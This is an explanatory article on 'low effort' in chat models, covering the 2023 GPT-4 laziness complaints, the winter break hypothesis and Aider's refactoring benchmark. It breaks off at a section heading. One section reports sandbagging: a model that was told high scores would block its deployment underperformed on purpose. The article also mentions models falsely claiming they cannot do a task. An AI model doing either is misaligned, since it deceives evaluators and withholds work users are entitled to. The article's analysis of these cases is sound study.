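# Low effort in chat models: unfinished answers, incentive prompts and what a benchmark run measures

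## What "low effort" means in a chat model

A chat model is a program that answers written messages in writing. ChatGPT and Claude are the most familiar products built on such models. Sometimes a chat model returns less than the user asked for, even though it can do the whole job. It may leave parts of a computer program unwritten, or list five items when the user wanted eight. Users call this "laziness", a word that spread with the complaints about OpenAI's GPT-4 in late 2023. The word describes how the output looks and implies no motive. The more exact term is "low effort", which means output that falls short of what the same model produces on the same task under another ordinary condition.

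### One token at a time

Chat models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often only part of a word. The model uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns those scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The answer ends when the software draws a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The end marker is drawn in the same way as any other token, so a list can stop after item five because the software drew the end marker where it could have drawn "6".

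The usual rule for turning scores into probabilities appears in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

P(i, T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the odds. Take three candidate tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.5 the leading token's share rises to about 0.87. At 0 the software simply takes the highest-scoring token every time.

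At any temperature above zero, two identical requests can get different answers by chance. Temperature 0 should prevent this, but in practice it often doesn't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025), Horace He and colleagues gave a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

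The server caused the variation. It processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round at each step, a different order can give a slightly different sum. Once He and colleagues made the order independent of the batch, all 1,000 answers matched. Differences this small matter mostly when the probabilities of competing tokens are already close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports a negligible effect on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one between about 0.2 and 0.8. But a single changed token can alter the rest of an answer, since every later token depends on the text before it.

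The model also usually reads a system prompt before the user's message. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines this as the instructions, guidelines and context that a model receives before the user's interaction begins. The developer or the company offering the product usually writes it, and most users never see it. A company can shorten the answers of everyone who uses its product by adding a one-line request for brief replies, without changing the model.

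### Where effort can vary

People put in more effort partly by concentrating harder at each step. A chat model has little room to do this, because in the standard design every new token takes one pass through the same stack of layers. The computation per token is therefore roughly the same for a proof as for a greeting, though it grows somewhat as the text gets longer because there is more earlier text to process.

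A chat model's responses can vary in the number of tokens, how much reasoning the model writes before the answer, and how much of the task the answer covers. A long answer can still cover little of the task, for example by devoting 600 words to one of five questions and skipping the rest.

Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science from letting models use more computing power in this way. Developers now sell this reasoning by the token, and some products have a reasoning effort setting that makes the model use more or fewer tokens on it. Users either choose a level or accept the default. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 26 models follow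 instructions about length and ran the reasoning models at medium effort wherever the setting existed, so the scores for those models measure their performance at medium effort.

Low effort takes four main forms:

- Placeholders: asked for a complete program, the model leaves a comment such as "implement method here" where a function should be.
- A template with "fill in the rest": asked for descriptions of twenty products, the model writes two and tells the user to continue in the same way.
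- Omitted items: asked for eight to ten challenges in aligning AI with human values, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave five in an experiment by Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*.
- Too little reasoning: given a scheduling puzzle, the model names the wrong day at once, though it finds the right one when told to work through the constraints first.

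Some of these are much easier to catch than others. Anyone who reads the code will see a placeholder. Noticing an omitted item requires counting, and Ma and Liu remark that GPT-4o gave no indication that it was stopping early. Too little reasoning is even harder to catch, because the answer looks finished but is wrong, and it reads the same as an answer from a model that cannot solve the puzzle.

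### What a model can do and what it tends to do

That last case depends on the distinction between capability and propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently it can perform them, "in specific conditions".

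The difference also shows up in the mathematics. In a standard model from test theory, the probability that a test taker succeeds on an item is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the item, and a sets how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty. More ability never hurts. Tendencies don't work like that, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out. A reckless investor and a paralysed one both do badly. So they give each item a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and multiply two curves:

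P = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. Success is likely only when θ is inside the band. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the ordinary one for capabilities.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried this on four tendencies, including risk aversion and the habit of answering questions without the necessary knowledge. They predicted performance better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. Thoroughness was not among the four, but too little or too much of it plausibly hurts performance too. A model strongly inclined to be brief will fail when asked for a whole program, as will one strongly inclined to elaborate when asked for a one-line fix. The larger test battery by Romero and colleagues covers 28 tendencies. Conscientiousness is probably the closest of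 these to what users find missing in a "lazy" answer.

If low effort is a matter of propensity, evaluators have to overcome it to measure capability. They do this through elicitation, the search for prompts, tools and settings under which a model performs at its best. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* presents elicitation as a guard against underestimating what models can do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites work by Glazunov and Brand, who raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times by giving the model tools and a chain of thought, among other techniques. It also acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible, so there is no clear point at which to stop. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a claim about capability that leaves out how the testers elicited it is really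 a claim about a testing configuration.

The definition of low effort compares an answer with what the model would produce under another ordinary condition, because nobody knows the model's best. Almost every answer would also count as low effort by that standard, which would make the term useless. An ordinary condition is one that a typical user or product might supply, such as a plainer instruction, a higher effort setting or a larger token limit. Retraining the model or spending a month engineering custom tools is not ordinary. Some cases will be borderline, but most of those that users complain about are not.

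### Changing one condition

Given this definition, one way to test for low effort is to keep the model and the task fixed, change one ordinary condition, and see whether the missing work appears. If it does, the model was able to do the work, and the first answer was low effort.

Ma and Liu asked GPT-4o for a 1,000-word essay and got 326 words. When they added a system instruction to be as detailed, exhaustive and lengthy as possible, they got 988. A reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek went from 130 words to 712 on the same task. Inability to write a longer essay therefore doesn't explain why GPT-4o's first one was so short.

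This kind of test is also easy to get wrong. Ma and Liu raised the temperature from 0 to 0.7 when they added the new instruction, so the instruction may not explain all of the difference. They also give only one word count for each condition, so a reader cannot tell how much the counts would vary if the test were repeated. And length is a good measure only when the user asked for length. GPT-4o's first answer to a five-part question about quantum mechanics was 313 words long and missed two of the parts, while its second was 552 words long. But Ma and Liu report which topics were covered only for the shorter answers, so a reader cannot tell whether the extra 239 words supplied the missing parts or padded the others.

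The push for detail did not help with the list of alignment challenges. GPT-4o wrote 299 words without it and 269 with it. This shows only that this particular change did not get GPT-4o to name eight challenges in AI alignment, not that it is incapable of doing so. A positive result on this test is good evidence of ability, but a negative one leaves the question open because some other change might have worked.

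Sometimes a model really does lack the ability. Zhang and colleagues found models that were fundamentally limited in producing long texts, as distinct from what they call "lazy strategies", such as stopping early or refusing outright. In some refusals, the model falsely claimed that it could not follow the instruction, so a model's own statement that it can't do a task is weak evidence that it can't.

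A positive result can also be due to chance. If a model completes a task on some attempts and not on others under the same condition, a difference between one answer before the change and one after it may be random. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an invented example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. The model starts out solving nine tasks every time. If it later solves six every time and the other four never, it has lost capability. If it instead still solves nine tasks at least once but none on all four attempts, its ceiling, the share of tasks it solves at least once, is still 90%, while its floor, the share it solves every time, has dropped to zero. With only one attempt per task, an evaluator could not tell these situations apart. The remedy is to repeat the request several times under each condition before comparing the results.

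Even a clear positive result does not show why the work was missing. Ma and Liu write that the models "choose" not to produce long text unless strongly prompted, but a word count cannot establish that the models made a choice.

### Low effort and sandbagging

A model may leave work out because it is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes sandbagging as "deliberate suppression of demonstrated capability". A shortfall is non-strategic if the model did not underperform in order to influence an evaluator, a developer or its own future.

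*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recounts an experiment that illustrates strategic low effort. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. It scored lower than without that warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. A stub in a user's web page seems different, because there is no apparent evaluator and the model has nothing to gain.

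The glossary by Bengio and colleagues defines sandbagging more broadly, as any performance below a model's capabilities on evaluations, "potentially" to avoid scrutiny or restrictions. Read literally, this includes a careless placeholder in a benchmark answer. The narrower definition is more useful here, and European regulation already makes a similar distinction. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU code as requiring developers to use methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Either problem makes a score too low, and changing one condition will not reliably show which is responsible, since the sandbagging model in the mathematics experiment also did better once the researchers removed the warning.

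## The GPT-4 complaints of late 2023

On 6 November 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to the GPT-4 model it had released in March. Developers could immediately try a preview, gpt-4-1106-preview, through OpenAI's API, which lets their programs send requests to a model. The preview accepted the equivalent of more than 300 pages of text in one prompt, and cost a third as much as GPT-4 per input token and half as much per output token. OpenAI also said it was better than earlier models at tasks that require following instructions carefully, such as writing in a set format. Within weeks, users were complaining that GPT-4 had become lazy.

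### From the first complaints to "much less lazy"

Digital Trends gathered some of the complaints from the social network X. Rohit Krishnan reported refusals, as well as truncated answers to requests that had previously received detailed ones. Nick Dobos, an app developer, asked ChatGPT to write the game Pong in SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for building app interfaces. ChatGPT left placeholders and to-do notes in the code, and kept doing so after Dobos told it not to. According to Jeffrey, in *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled*, another user wanted a data file with entries for many products. ChatGPT replied that the full extraction would be "quite lengthy" and offered a template with a single entry, adding that "you can fill in the rest of the data as needed".

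Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, made a more careful comparison between coding sessions from July and new ones. He concluded that GPT-4 could still work out how to fix his code, but now explained the fix and left him to make it. This was still one person's impression of two versions of GPT-4, months apart. When users made similar complaints in the summer, Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, had suggested a different explanation, that heavy users may see a decline that isn't there.

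On 8 December, OpenAI acknowledged the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier" in a post from ChatGPT's X account, this time without blaming users. It wrote, "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional". It called model behaviour unpredictable and said it was looking into a fix.

When one person asked how a model could change if nobody had changed it, OpenAI answered that the model had not "somehow changed itself", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT has been getting 'lazier'*. Differences in behaviour can be subtle and affect only some prompts, so customers and employees may take a long time to notice them. On this account, the fault was probably already there on 11 November, and users took a few weeks to notice it.

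Further posts described how such a fault could get into a product. Two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in writing style, how often they refuse and how well they do on tests. OpenAI called the process "artisanal", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*. Before a release, the company ran the new model on stored test questions and compared it with the old one on live users, then judged whether it was an improvement overall. A model can pass that kind of test and still be worse for some users, because the average may go up if the model improves on most requests but leaves long programs unfinished.

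Some users found ways around the problem. One told ChatGPT that he had no fingers and needed the whole thing written out, and reported that this worked. *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'* (Nagpaul, 2024) describes another user who typed "yes you can" in reply to a claim that ChatGPT could not browse the internet, and got it to browse. These are informal versions of the test for low effort, but neither user reported repeating the original request to check whether it would have worked on a second try.

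On 25 January 2024, OpenAI released another preview, gpt-4-0125-preview, to address the complaints. By then more than 70% of requests from GPT-4's API customers were going to GPT-4 Turbo. The announcement, *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), describes the new preview as more thorough at tasks like code generation and "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness' where the model doesn't complete a task". It gives no figures for either model, though outside measurements exist from the benchmark of the coding tool Aider. On 4 February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that after a slow start to the year the model "should now be much less lazy".

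OpenAI therefore confirmed that the problem existed and was unintended. Will Depue, an OpenAI employee, also wrote in December that the company was working on "a recent laziness issue". But OpenAI never explained the cause, estimated how many requests were affected, or described what it had changed in the January model.

The statement of 8 December was only about the model and did not mention the system prompt, which OpenAI could have changed separately. Mollick noted that ChatGPT's mobile app used a different prompt that produced shorter answers. Users' other theories included overloaded servers and OpenAI limiting answers to save money. Digital Trends found no clear explanation, and there is still not enough public evidence to choose between these theories.

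### The earlier dispute over GPT-4's decline

A July 2023 study had apparently shown that GPT-4 had got worse, so many people were ready to believe it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared two snapshots of GPT-4, fixed versions from March and June that OpenAI offered through its API. They asked each snapshot to reason step by step about whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. They also set 50 easy programming problems from LeetCode, a website that runs submitted code against tests. The share of answers that the site accepted without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

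Both results have explanations that don't involve a loss of ability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers were prime. They then tested both snapshots on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March snapshot almost always called a number prime, and the June snapshot almost always called it composite.

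To see what this does to the score, suppose that a model answers "prime" a fraction q of the time, whatever the number. Then

accuracy on primes = q

accuracy on composites = 1 − q

accuracy on an even mixture = ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

If a model's rate of answering "prime", q, falls from 0.976 to 0.024 regardless of the number it is given, its accuracy seems to plummet on a test made up only of primes. On an even mixture of primes and composites, it scores 50% both times, no better than guessing. The snapshots' answers had changed a great deal, but neither snapshot was any good at recognising primes.

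The June snapshot had also stopped showing its work. Its answers averaged 3.8 characters, against 821.2 in March, so it was typically answering just "No". Narayanan and Kapoor found that when the March snapshot was asked about 19,997, it listed the primes it needed to try as divisors and stated that none of them divided the number, but never did the divisions. They concluded that most of the March snapshot's longer answers only imitated the procedure, though they admitted that the line between carrying it out and imitating it is unclear. If they are right, the longer answers contained hardly any more work than the short ones.

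The programming result turned on punctuation. Chen and colleagues had asked for the code only. The June snapshot put a code fence around its answers, which means a line of three backticks and the word "python" above the code and three more backticks below. Chat interfaces turn these marks into a neatly formatted box. LeetCode treats them as part of the program and rejects it. In a revised version of the study, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and submitted the code again:

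| GPT-4 snapshot | Accepted as written | Accepted after removing non-code text |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 52% | 52% |
| June 2023 | 10% | 70% |

So the June snapshot was writing more correct programs than the March one, but the original test had recorded a steep decline. The revised study had a similar result when it instructed GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets. Compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June snapshot did use the brackets, but it capitalised the first letter of the answer.

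Narayanan and Kapoor argued that all of this was a change in behaviour, not capability. Models get their abilities mainly from pre-training, which is long and expensive, and which a developer does not repeat for an existing model. Developers regularly redo fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, which shapes how a model responds and can bring out or suppress an ability. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said they had found no evidence that capability had been lost, though slightly different prompts were needed to elicit it.

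This reply accounts for the two headline figures, but not for everything in the revised study. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4 count happy numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 19 leads to 82, 68, 100 and then 1. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without that request, it was low both times, at 27.0% and 32.0%. The correct answer varied from question to question, and the March snapshot got most of the questions right when it reasoned.

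The loss of 48 percentage points appeared only where the prompt asked for reasoning, which suggests that the June snapshot no longer responded to that request as the March one had. The comparison does not show whether another prompt would have recovered those points. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that a frustrated user would take little comfort in hearing that an ability still exists but needs new prompts, and that such a change in behaviour may break software built on the API.

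Chen and colleagues also compared repeated runs of the same snapshot to tell drift from chance. On a survey of opinion questions, two runs of GPT-3.5's March snapshot disagreed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of its June snapshot disagreed on 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of its answers changed, which is too many for random variation alone to explain. But James Zou, one of the three authors, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were improving or declining.

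In December, Zou compared the laziness reports to the drift the study had found, according to CIO Dive. The comparison supports the idea that an update can change behaviour unintentionally, but it is weaker evidence that the November model could still do everything its predecessor could. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument assumes that both snapshots came from the same pre-training, whereas GPT-4 Turbo accepted longer prompts and knew about events up to April 2023, so OpenAI had changed more than the model's style of response. The faults also differed, because a program can strip a code fence from an answer but can't recover a function the model never wrote.

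### The winter break hypothesis

Someone replying to OpenAI's post of 8 December guessed that language models might get "seasonal depression". They reasoned that because models imitate people and most people live in the northern hemisphere, a model that knows the date might be less useful in winter. This became known as the "winter break hypothesis". In another version, the model had learned from its training text that people slow down before the holidays.

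The idea has some basis, because chat models often receive the date. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes how many providers insert it into the system prompt, above anything the user or developer has written. If text written in December were less detailed than text written in May, a model trained on both could write less when its prompt contained a December date. Matei Zaharia, who co-wrote the drift study, thought this was possible.

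Rob Lynch, a product manager at a legal data company, tested the hypothesis on 11 December. He gave GPT-4 Turbo a single coding task through the API, which was to implement a machine learning task without using existing libraries. He wrote two system prompts, one giving the month as May and the other as December, and collected 477 completions with each. Lynch reported in a post, reproduced by Willison (2023), that the May completions averaged 4,298 characters and the December ones 4,086. A t-test comparing the two averages gave p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷.

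The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two system prompts led to the same average length. Here it is about one in four million. This is evidence that the average lengths differ, but it doesn't show that the difference is large. The size of the difference needs a separate calculation.

In characters, the gap is 4,298 − 4,086 = 212. Divided by the May average, that is 4.9%. Whether 212 characters is a lot also depends on how much the completions vary anyway, so statisticians divide the gap by the standard deviation s, a measure of the typical spread around the average. The result is the effect size d:

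d = (mean for May − mean for December) / s

With n completions in each group, the t-test uses the statistic

t = d × √(n / 2)

and a larger t means a smaller p. This makes it possible to work backwards from Lynch's figures. For 477 completions per group, a two-sided p of 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a t of about 5.2. Then

d = 5.2 / √(477 / 2) = 5.2 / 15.4 ≈ 0.34

The implied standard deviation is 212 / 0.34, or roughly 620 characters, so changing the month shifted the average length by about a third of the usual spread between completions. If the lengths follow a bell curve, a random May completion would be longer than a random December one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the month had no effect. Someone who used the model a few times in each month would probably not notice the difference.

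The formula for t also shows where the tiny p-value came from. The effect size d does not depend on how many completions Lynch collected, but t grows with the square root of n. With d held at 0.34, the same difference gives very different p-values:

| Completions per month | t | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| 80 | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| 477 | 5.2 | 0.0000002 |

Most people would have dismissed the difference as noise if Lynch had collected only 20 completions per month. If he had collected 10,000, a gap of only 46 characters, or 1%, would have produced the same p-value. The 95% confidence interval is more informative, and puts the gap between about 130 and 290 characters, or 3% to 7% of the May average.

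### Attempts to repeat the test

The researcher Ian Arawjo tried to reproduce the result and could not. He used ChainForge, a program for comparing prompts, with 80 completions for each month. A t-test gave a p-value of about 0.089, above the usual threshold of 0.05. *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, a secondhand summary by Ximalaya Technology Team, reports these figures.

This is weaker evidence against Lynch's finding than it appears. If the true effect was exactly the size he found, a test with 80 completions per month would have only about a 56% chance of crossing the 0.05 threshold. Raising that chance to 80% would have required about 140 completions per month. A p-value of 0.089 with 80 completions per month corresponds to an effect size of about 0.27. If the difference ran in the same direction as Lynch's, the two results are close, even though only one is statistically significant.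 According to the summary, the choice between counting characters and counting tokens may also have affected the outcome.

Jeffrey writes that an unnamed person independently reproduced Lynch's result, but CIO Dive reports that some users had trouble doing so. Zaharia told CIO Dive that the difference was small and "could well just be due to chance". If Zaharia meant random variation between completions, Lynch's p-value makes that explanation very unlikely, provided Lynch ran the test as described.

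The p-value also does not account for chance differences between particular tasks or dates. Lynch measured one pair of system prompts on one task. More completions made that measurement more precise but added no tasks or dates. Weighing two people 477 times each, one born in May and one in December, would show which of them is heavier, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether people born in December weigh less. To test the hypothesis about December, Lynch would have needed many tasks and several dates in each season.

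Length is also a poor measure of quality. A gap of 212 characters might be a missing function, or a few comments and an unnecessary closing explanation. The drift study had already shown that length and quality can change independently. GPT-4's code was about 20% longer in June than in March, and LeetCode accepted far less of it as written, but more of it was correct once the code fences were removed. Because Lynch counted only characters, his figures cannot show whether the December programs were less complete or worked less well.

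### Later tests of the date

In 2026, two groups ran the kind of broader experiment needed to answer the question, though they used other models and were not mainly testing the winter break hypothesis. Both found that the date matters, in a way that makes Lynch's result less surprising and the seasonal explanation less likely.

Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested six openly available models on four benchmarks. They ran the models at temperature 0 and kept everything but the date fixed, so repeating a run with the same date gave identical answers. They used nine ordinary dates between 2024 and 2026. Between two of these dates, a median of 6.6% of the questions switched from right to wrong or the reverse. Moving the date by a single day flipped 4.3%. Total scores changed much less because the flips largely cancelled out. One small model, SmolLM3, changed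 its result on 20.5% of a set of programming problems while its score moved by 3.5 percentage points.

Changing the date also made individual answers longer or shorter, by an average of 5% for the steadiest of the six models and 27% for the least steady. These are changes in single answers, in either direction, so they are not directly comparable with Lynch's 5% shift in an average. But they show that a model's output can change with the date even when the date has no particular meaning. Any two system prompts that differ by a word may give slightly different average lengths on a given task, and with 477 completions each, a t-test will often detect the difference.

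Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested directly for a seasonal pattern. They ran nine models on three sets of multiple-choice questions with every date in 2024. Accuracy depended on the date, differing by up to 6 percentage points between a model's best and worst days, but the models showed no shared trend over the year. The median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02, where 0 means no trend and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

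A test for a steady trend could miss a dip confined to December. But if December dates hurt models in general, different models should score below their averages on the same dates. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the models in pairs and found that a date moved both scores in the same direction, above or below their yearly averages, 51% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. If every December date had pulled every model below its average, the figure would have been around 54%. The result is evidence against a December drop shared across models, but it doesn't rule out a faint effect or one limited to a single model.

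They also tried six wordings of the system prompt on one model, Llama 3.1 (8B), and accuracy varied as much as it had across the dates. The date seems to act like any other short text at the top of a prompt. GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, was also sensitive to the date. Over one week in December 2025, its score on a set of difficult science questions varied by up to 4%, while repeated runs on the same date gave identical scores.

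Neither group tested GPT-4 Turbo, and the search for a seasonal pattern covered only multiple-choice accuracy, which does not show whether a model leaves programs unfinished. A small December effect on the length of GPT-4 Turbo's code therefore remains possible, but it would be a poor explanation for the complaints. They began in November and were about missing functions and single-entry templates, which are much larger shortfalls than 5% of a program's length. If the month had been the cause, developers could also have fixed the problem by changing one word in the system prompt, without a new model from OpenAI.

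## Aider's benchmark for unfinished code

The most detailed public measurements of GPT-4 Turbo's placeholders come from Aider, an open-source program for editing code with a chat model from the command line. The user describes a change, the model writes it in a set format, and Aider applies it to the files. A placeholder can do more harm in Aider than in a chat window, because Aider may replace working code with it.

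Aider's developer, Paul Gauthier, already had a benchmark of 133 short Python exercises from the teaching site Exercism, but GPT-4 Turbo left code unfinished on only two or three of them. Those had the most code and involved refactoring, which means reorganising a program without changing what it does. So Gauthier built a new benchmark from refactoring tasks in large files and published the first results in Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*.

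### Moving a method out of a class

The tasks come from nine open-source Python projects listed on Aider's *refactor benchmark* page, including the web framework Django and the machine learning library PyTorch. Gauthier wrote a script to search their code for long methods, which are functions that belong to a larger unit called a class. The class had to contain at least twice as much code as the method, and the method could not use the object it belonged to, so that moving it out of the class would be simple. The script found 89 suitable files, and each became one task.

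One task concerns `_set_csrf_cookie`, a method in Django's `CsrfViewMiddleware` class. The model has to turn it into a standalone function with the same name, and change any calls to `self._set_csrf_cookie` so that they use the new function. This is mostly cutting and pasting, since the code is already in the file. A lazy answer might contain this:

```python
def _set_csrf_cookie(request, response):
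    # ... include original method body ...
    pass
```

To catch such answers, the benchmark converts the edited file into a syntax tree, the structure that Python builds from code before running it. Every function, argument and operation is a node. The tree omits comments, so a comment standing in for forty lines of code adds no nodes. The function above has five nodes: the function itself, its argument list, two arguments and `pass`. The methods Gauthier selected have about 100 or more.

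An answer passes if it meets four conditions:

- The edited file is valid Python.
- The function exists outside the class.
- The function has about as many nodes as the original method.
- The class is still there, and has shrunk by about the size of the method.

The lazy answer fails the third condition. Without `pass`, it would fail the first, because a function that contains only a comment is a syntax error in Python.

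Gauthier calls this a basic check, not a rigorous test of whether the refactoring is correct. The check never runs the code. A function with a wrong variable name has as many nodes as the correct one, and none of the four conditions directly tests whether the model updated the calls. Aider also separately counts "lazy comments", such as new comments containing "...".

### Two ways to write an edit

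The simplest way for a model to edit a file is to write the whole file again. But this uses many tokens and limits how large the file can be, as Aider's *Editing format* page explains. Aider had therefore been asking GPT-4 Turbo for "search/replace blocks", which contain only the text to change and its replacement:

```
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    print("Hello!")
=======
    print("Goodbye!")
>>>>>>> REPLACE
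```

Aider finds the upper text in the file and puts the lower text in its place.

The alternative that Gauthier tested was the unified diff, which many programmers know from the version control program Git. A minus sign marks a line to remove and a plus sign marks a line to add. The other lines show where the change belongs:

```
@@ ... @@
 def main(args):
     # show a greeting
-    print("Hello!")
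+    print("Goodbye!")
     return
```

An ordinary unified diff has line numbers between the @ signs. Gauthier told the model to omit them because GPT-4 handled line numbers badly. Without them, Aider treats the diff as another search and replace. It looks for the unmarked and minus lines together, then replaces them with the unmarked and plus lines.

The two formats therefore contain much the same information. In either one, the model generally has to write a method out twice to move it, once exactly as it stands so that Aider can find and remove it, and once in its new place. If the model drops a comment or a blank line from the first copy, the text no longer matches the file and the edit may fail.

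GPT-4 often made such mistakes, so Gauthier wrote code to repair faulty diffs, for example by adjusting the indentation or splitting a large edit into smaller ones. Turning these repairs off produced nine times as many editing errors on the older Exercism benchmark. Gauthier also told the model to replace whole blocks of code, such as functions, instead of scattered lines. Leaving out this instruction increased errors by 30–50%. The new format came with these instructions and repair code, and the post does not show how much of the improvement came from the diff notation alone.

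### What the switch to unified diffs changed

With the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo, the score rose from 20% to 61%. Gauthier gives the scores as percentages, but converting them into tasks makes them easier to compare with the lazy comments:

| November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo | Search/replace blocks | Unified diffs |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20% | 61% |
| Tasks passed, out of 89 | 18 | 54 |
| Tasks failed | 71 | 35 |
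| Tasks with lazy comments | 12 | 4 |
| Failed tasks without lazy comments | at least 59 | at least 31 |

The "3X" in the post's title refers to the drop from 12 tasks with lazy comments to 4, while the number of passes rose by 36. Even if all 12 of those tasks had failed under the old format and passed under the new one, they would account for only a third of the additional passes.

Most of the gain therefore probably came from something else, most likely from more edits that Aider could apply correctly. Gauthier's *Refactoring leaderboard* also lists how often each model used the edit format correctly. It has no such figure for the November model with search/replace blocks, but it does for the model's April 2024 successor, which used search/replace blocks correctly on 6.8% of tasks and unified diffs on 30.7%. The successor's score rose from 21.4% to 34.1% with the switch to unified diffs.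 A task can still pass after a faulty edit because Aider asks the model for a corrected version.

CEDARScript's developers, who were promoting a rival edit format, ran the same 89 tasks in October 2024. With one of Aider's formats, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 18.0% on the first try. It left only two lazy comments, too few to explain its 73 failures, but 58 tasks had malformed edits. With CEDARScript, the model passed 77.5% and left no lazy comments. The true gain may be much smaller, because the developers had an interest in the result and Gauthier's leaderboard lists the same model at 49.4% with the older Aider format.

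The same developers had a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, write out whole files. It used the format correctly every time, but left 28 lazy comments and passed 41.6% of tasks on the first try. With CEDARScript it left none and passed 76.4%. It also produced 96% fewer tokens, which suggests that it was no longer copying out most of the code. An edit format can thus reduce placeholders by giving the model less code to write.

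A more recent experiment shows that the edit format can matter a lot even when there is little to omit. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, the security researcher Can Bölük (@_can1357, 2026) tested 16 models on 180 tasks, with three runs per task. Each task was to fix a small bug that Bölük had introduced into a file from React, a JavaScript library. Changing only the edit tool raised the score of xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 from 6.7% to 68.3%. The weaker tool required a strict patch format. The better one labelled every line with a short code, so the model could refer to a line without copying it.

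### Could hidden omissions explain the gain?

A model can leave code out without writing a lazy comment, for example by dropping lines silently or using a placeholder that the count does not include. If enough code is missing, the answer fails the node check and appears in the table as a failure without a lazy comment.

Omissions could explain the whole gain only if the switch to unified diffs fixed at least 24 of these hidden cases as well as all twelve visible ones. That seems unlikely, but Gauthier did not publish a breakdown of the failures that could rule it out. Some failures also belong to both categories. Gauthier found that when GPT-4 copied the old text into a diff, it sometimes skipped code it did not intend to change. Aider then couldn't find a match, so the missing code looked like a formatting error.

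The lazy comments are better evidence of low effort. At least eight of the twelve tasks that had them under the old format had none under the new one, with the same model and request. Some of those tasks might also have had none if Gauthier had run the old format again. Gauthier suggests that the model writes more rigorously in a unified diff because diffs are usually meant for a program to read, whereas a person can follow an informal note about what to fill in. The drop in lazy comments fits this explanation, but Gauthier did not test it separately from the other changes.

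The June 2023 version of GPT-4 improved almost as much, from 26% with search/replace blocks to 59% with unified diffs. (Bölük mistakenly attributes these figures to GPT-4 Turbo.) The June model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, held only about 8,000 tokens, and 28% of the files were too large to fit, so it could not have scored above 72%. Among the tasks that did fit, its pass rate rose from about 36% to about 82%.

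That 82% isn't comparable with the November model's 61%, which includes the largest files. But the June model's gain shows that search/replace blocks were also a problem for the model before GPT-4 Turbo. Gauthier gives no count of lazy comments for the June model, so we can't tell from the gain whether that model left out less code with unified diffs.

### A prompt with four appeals

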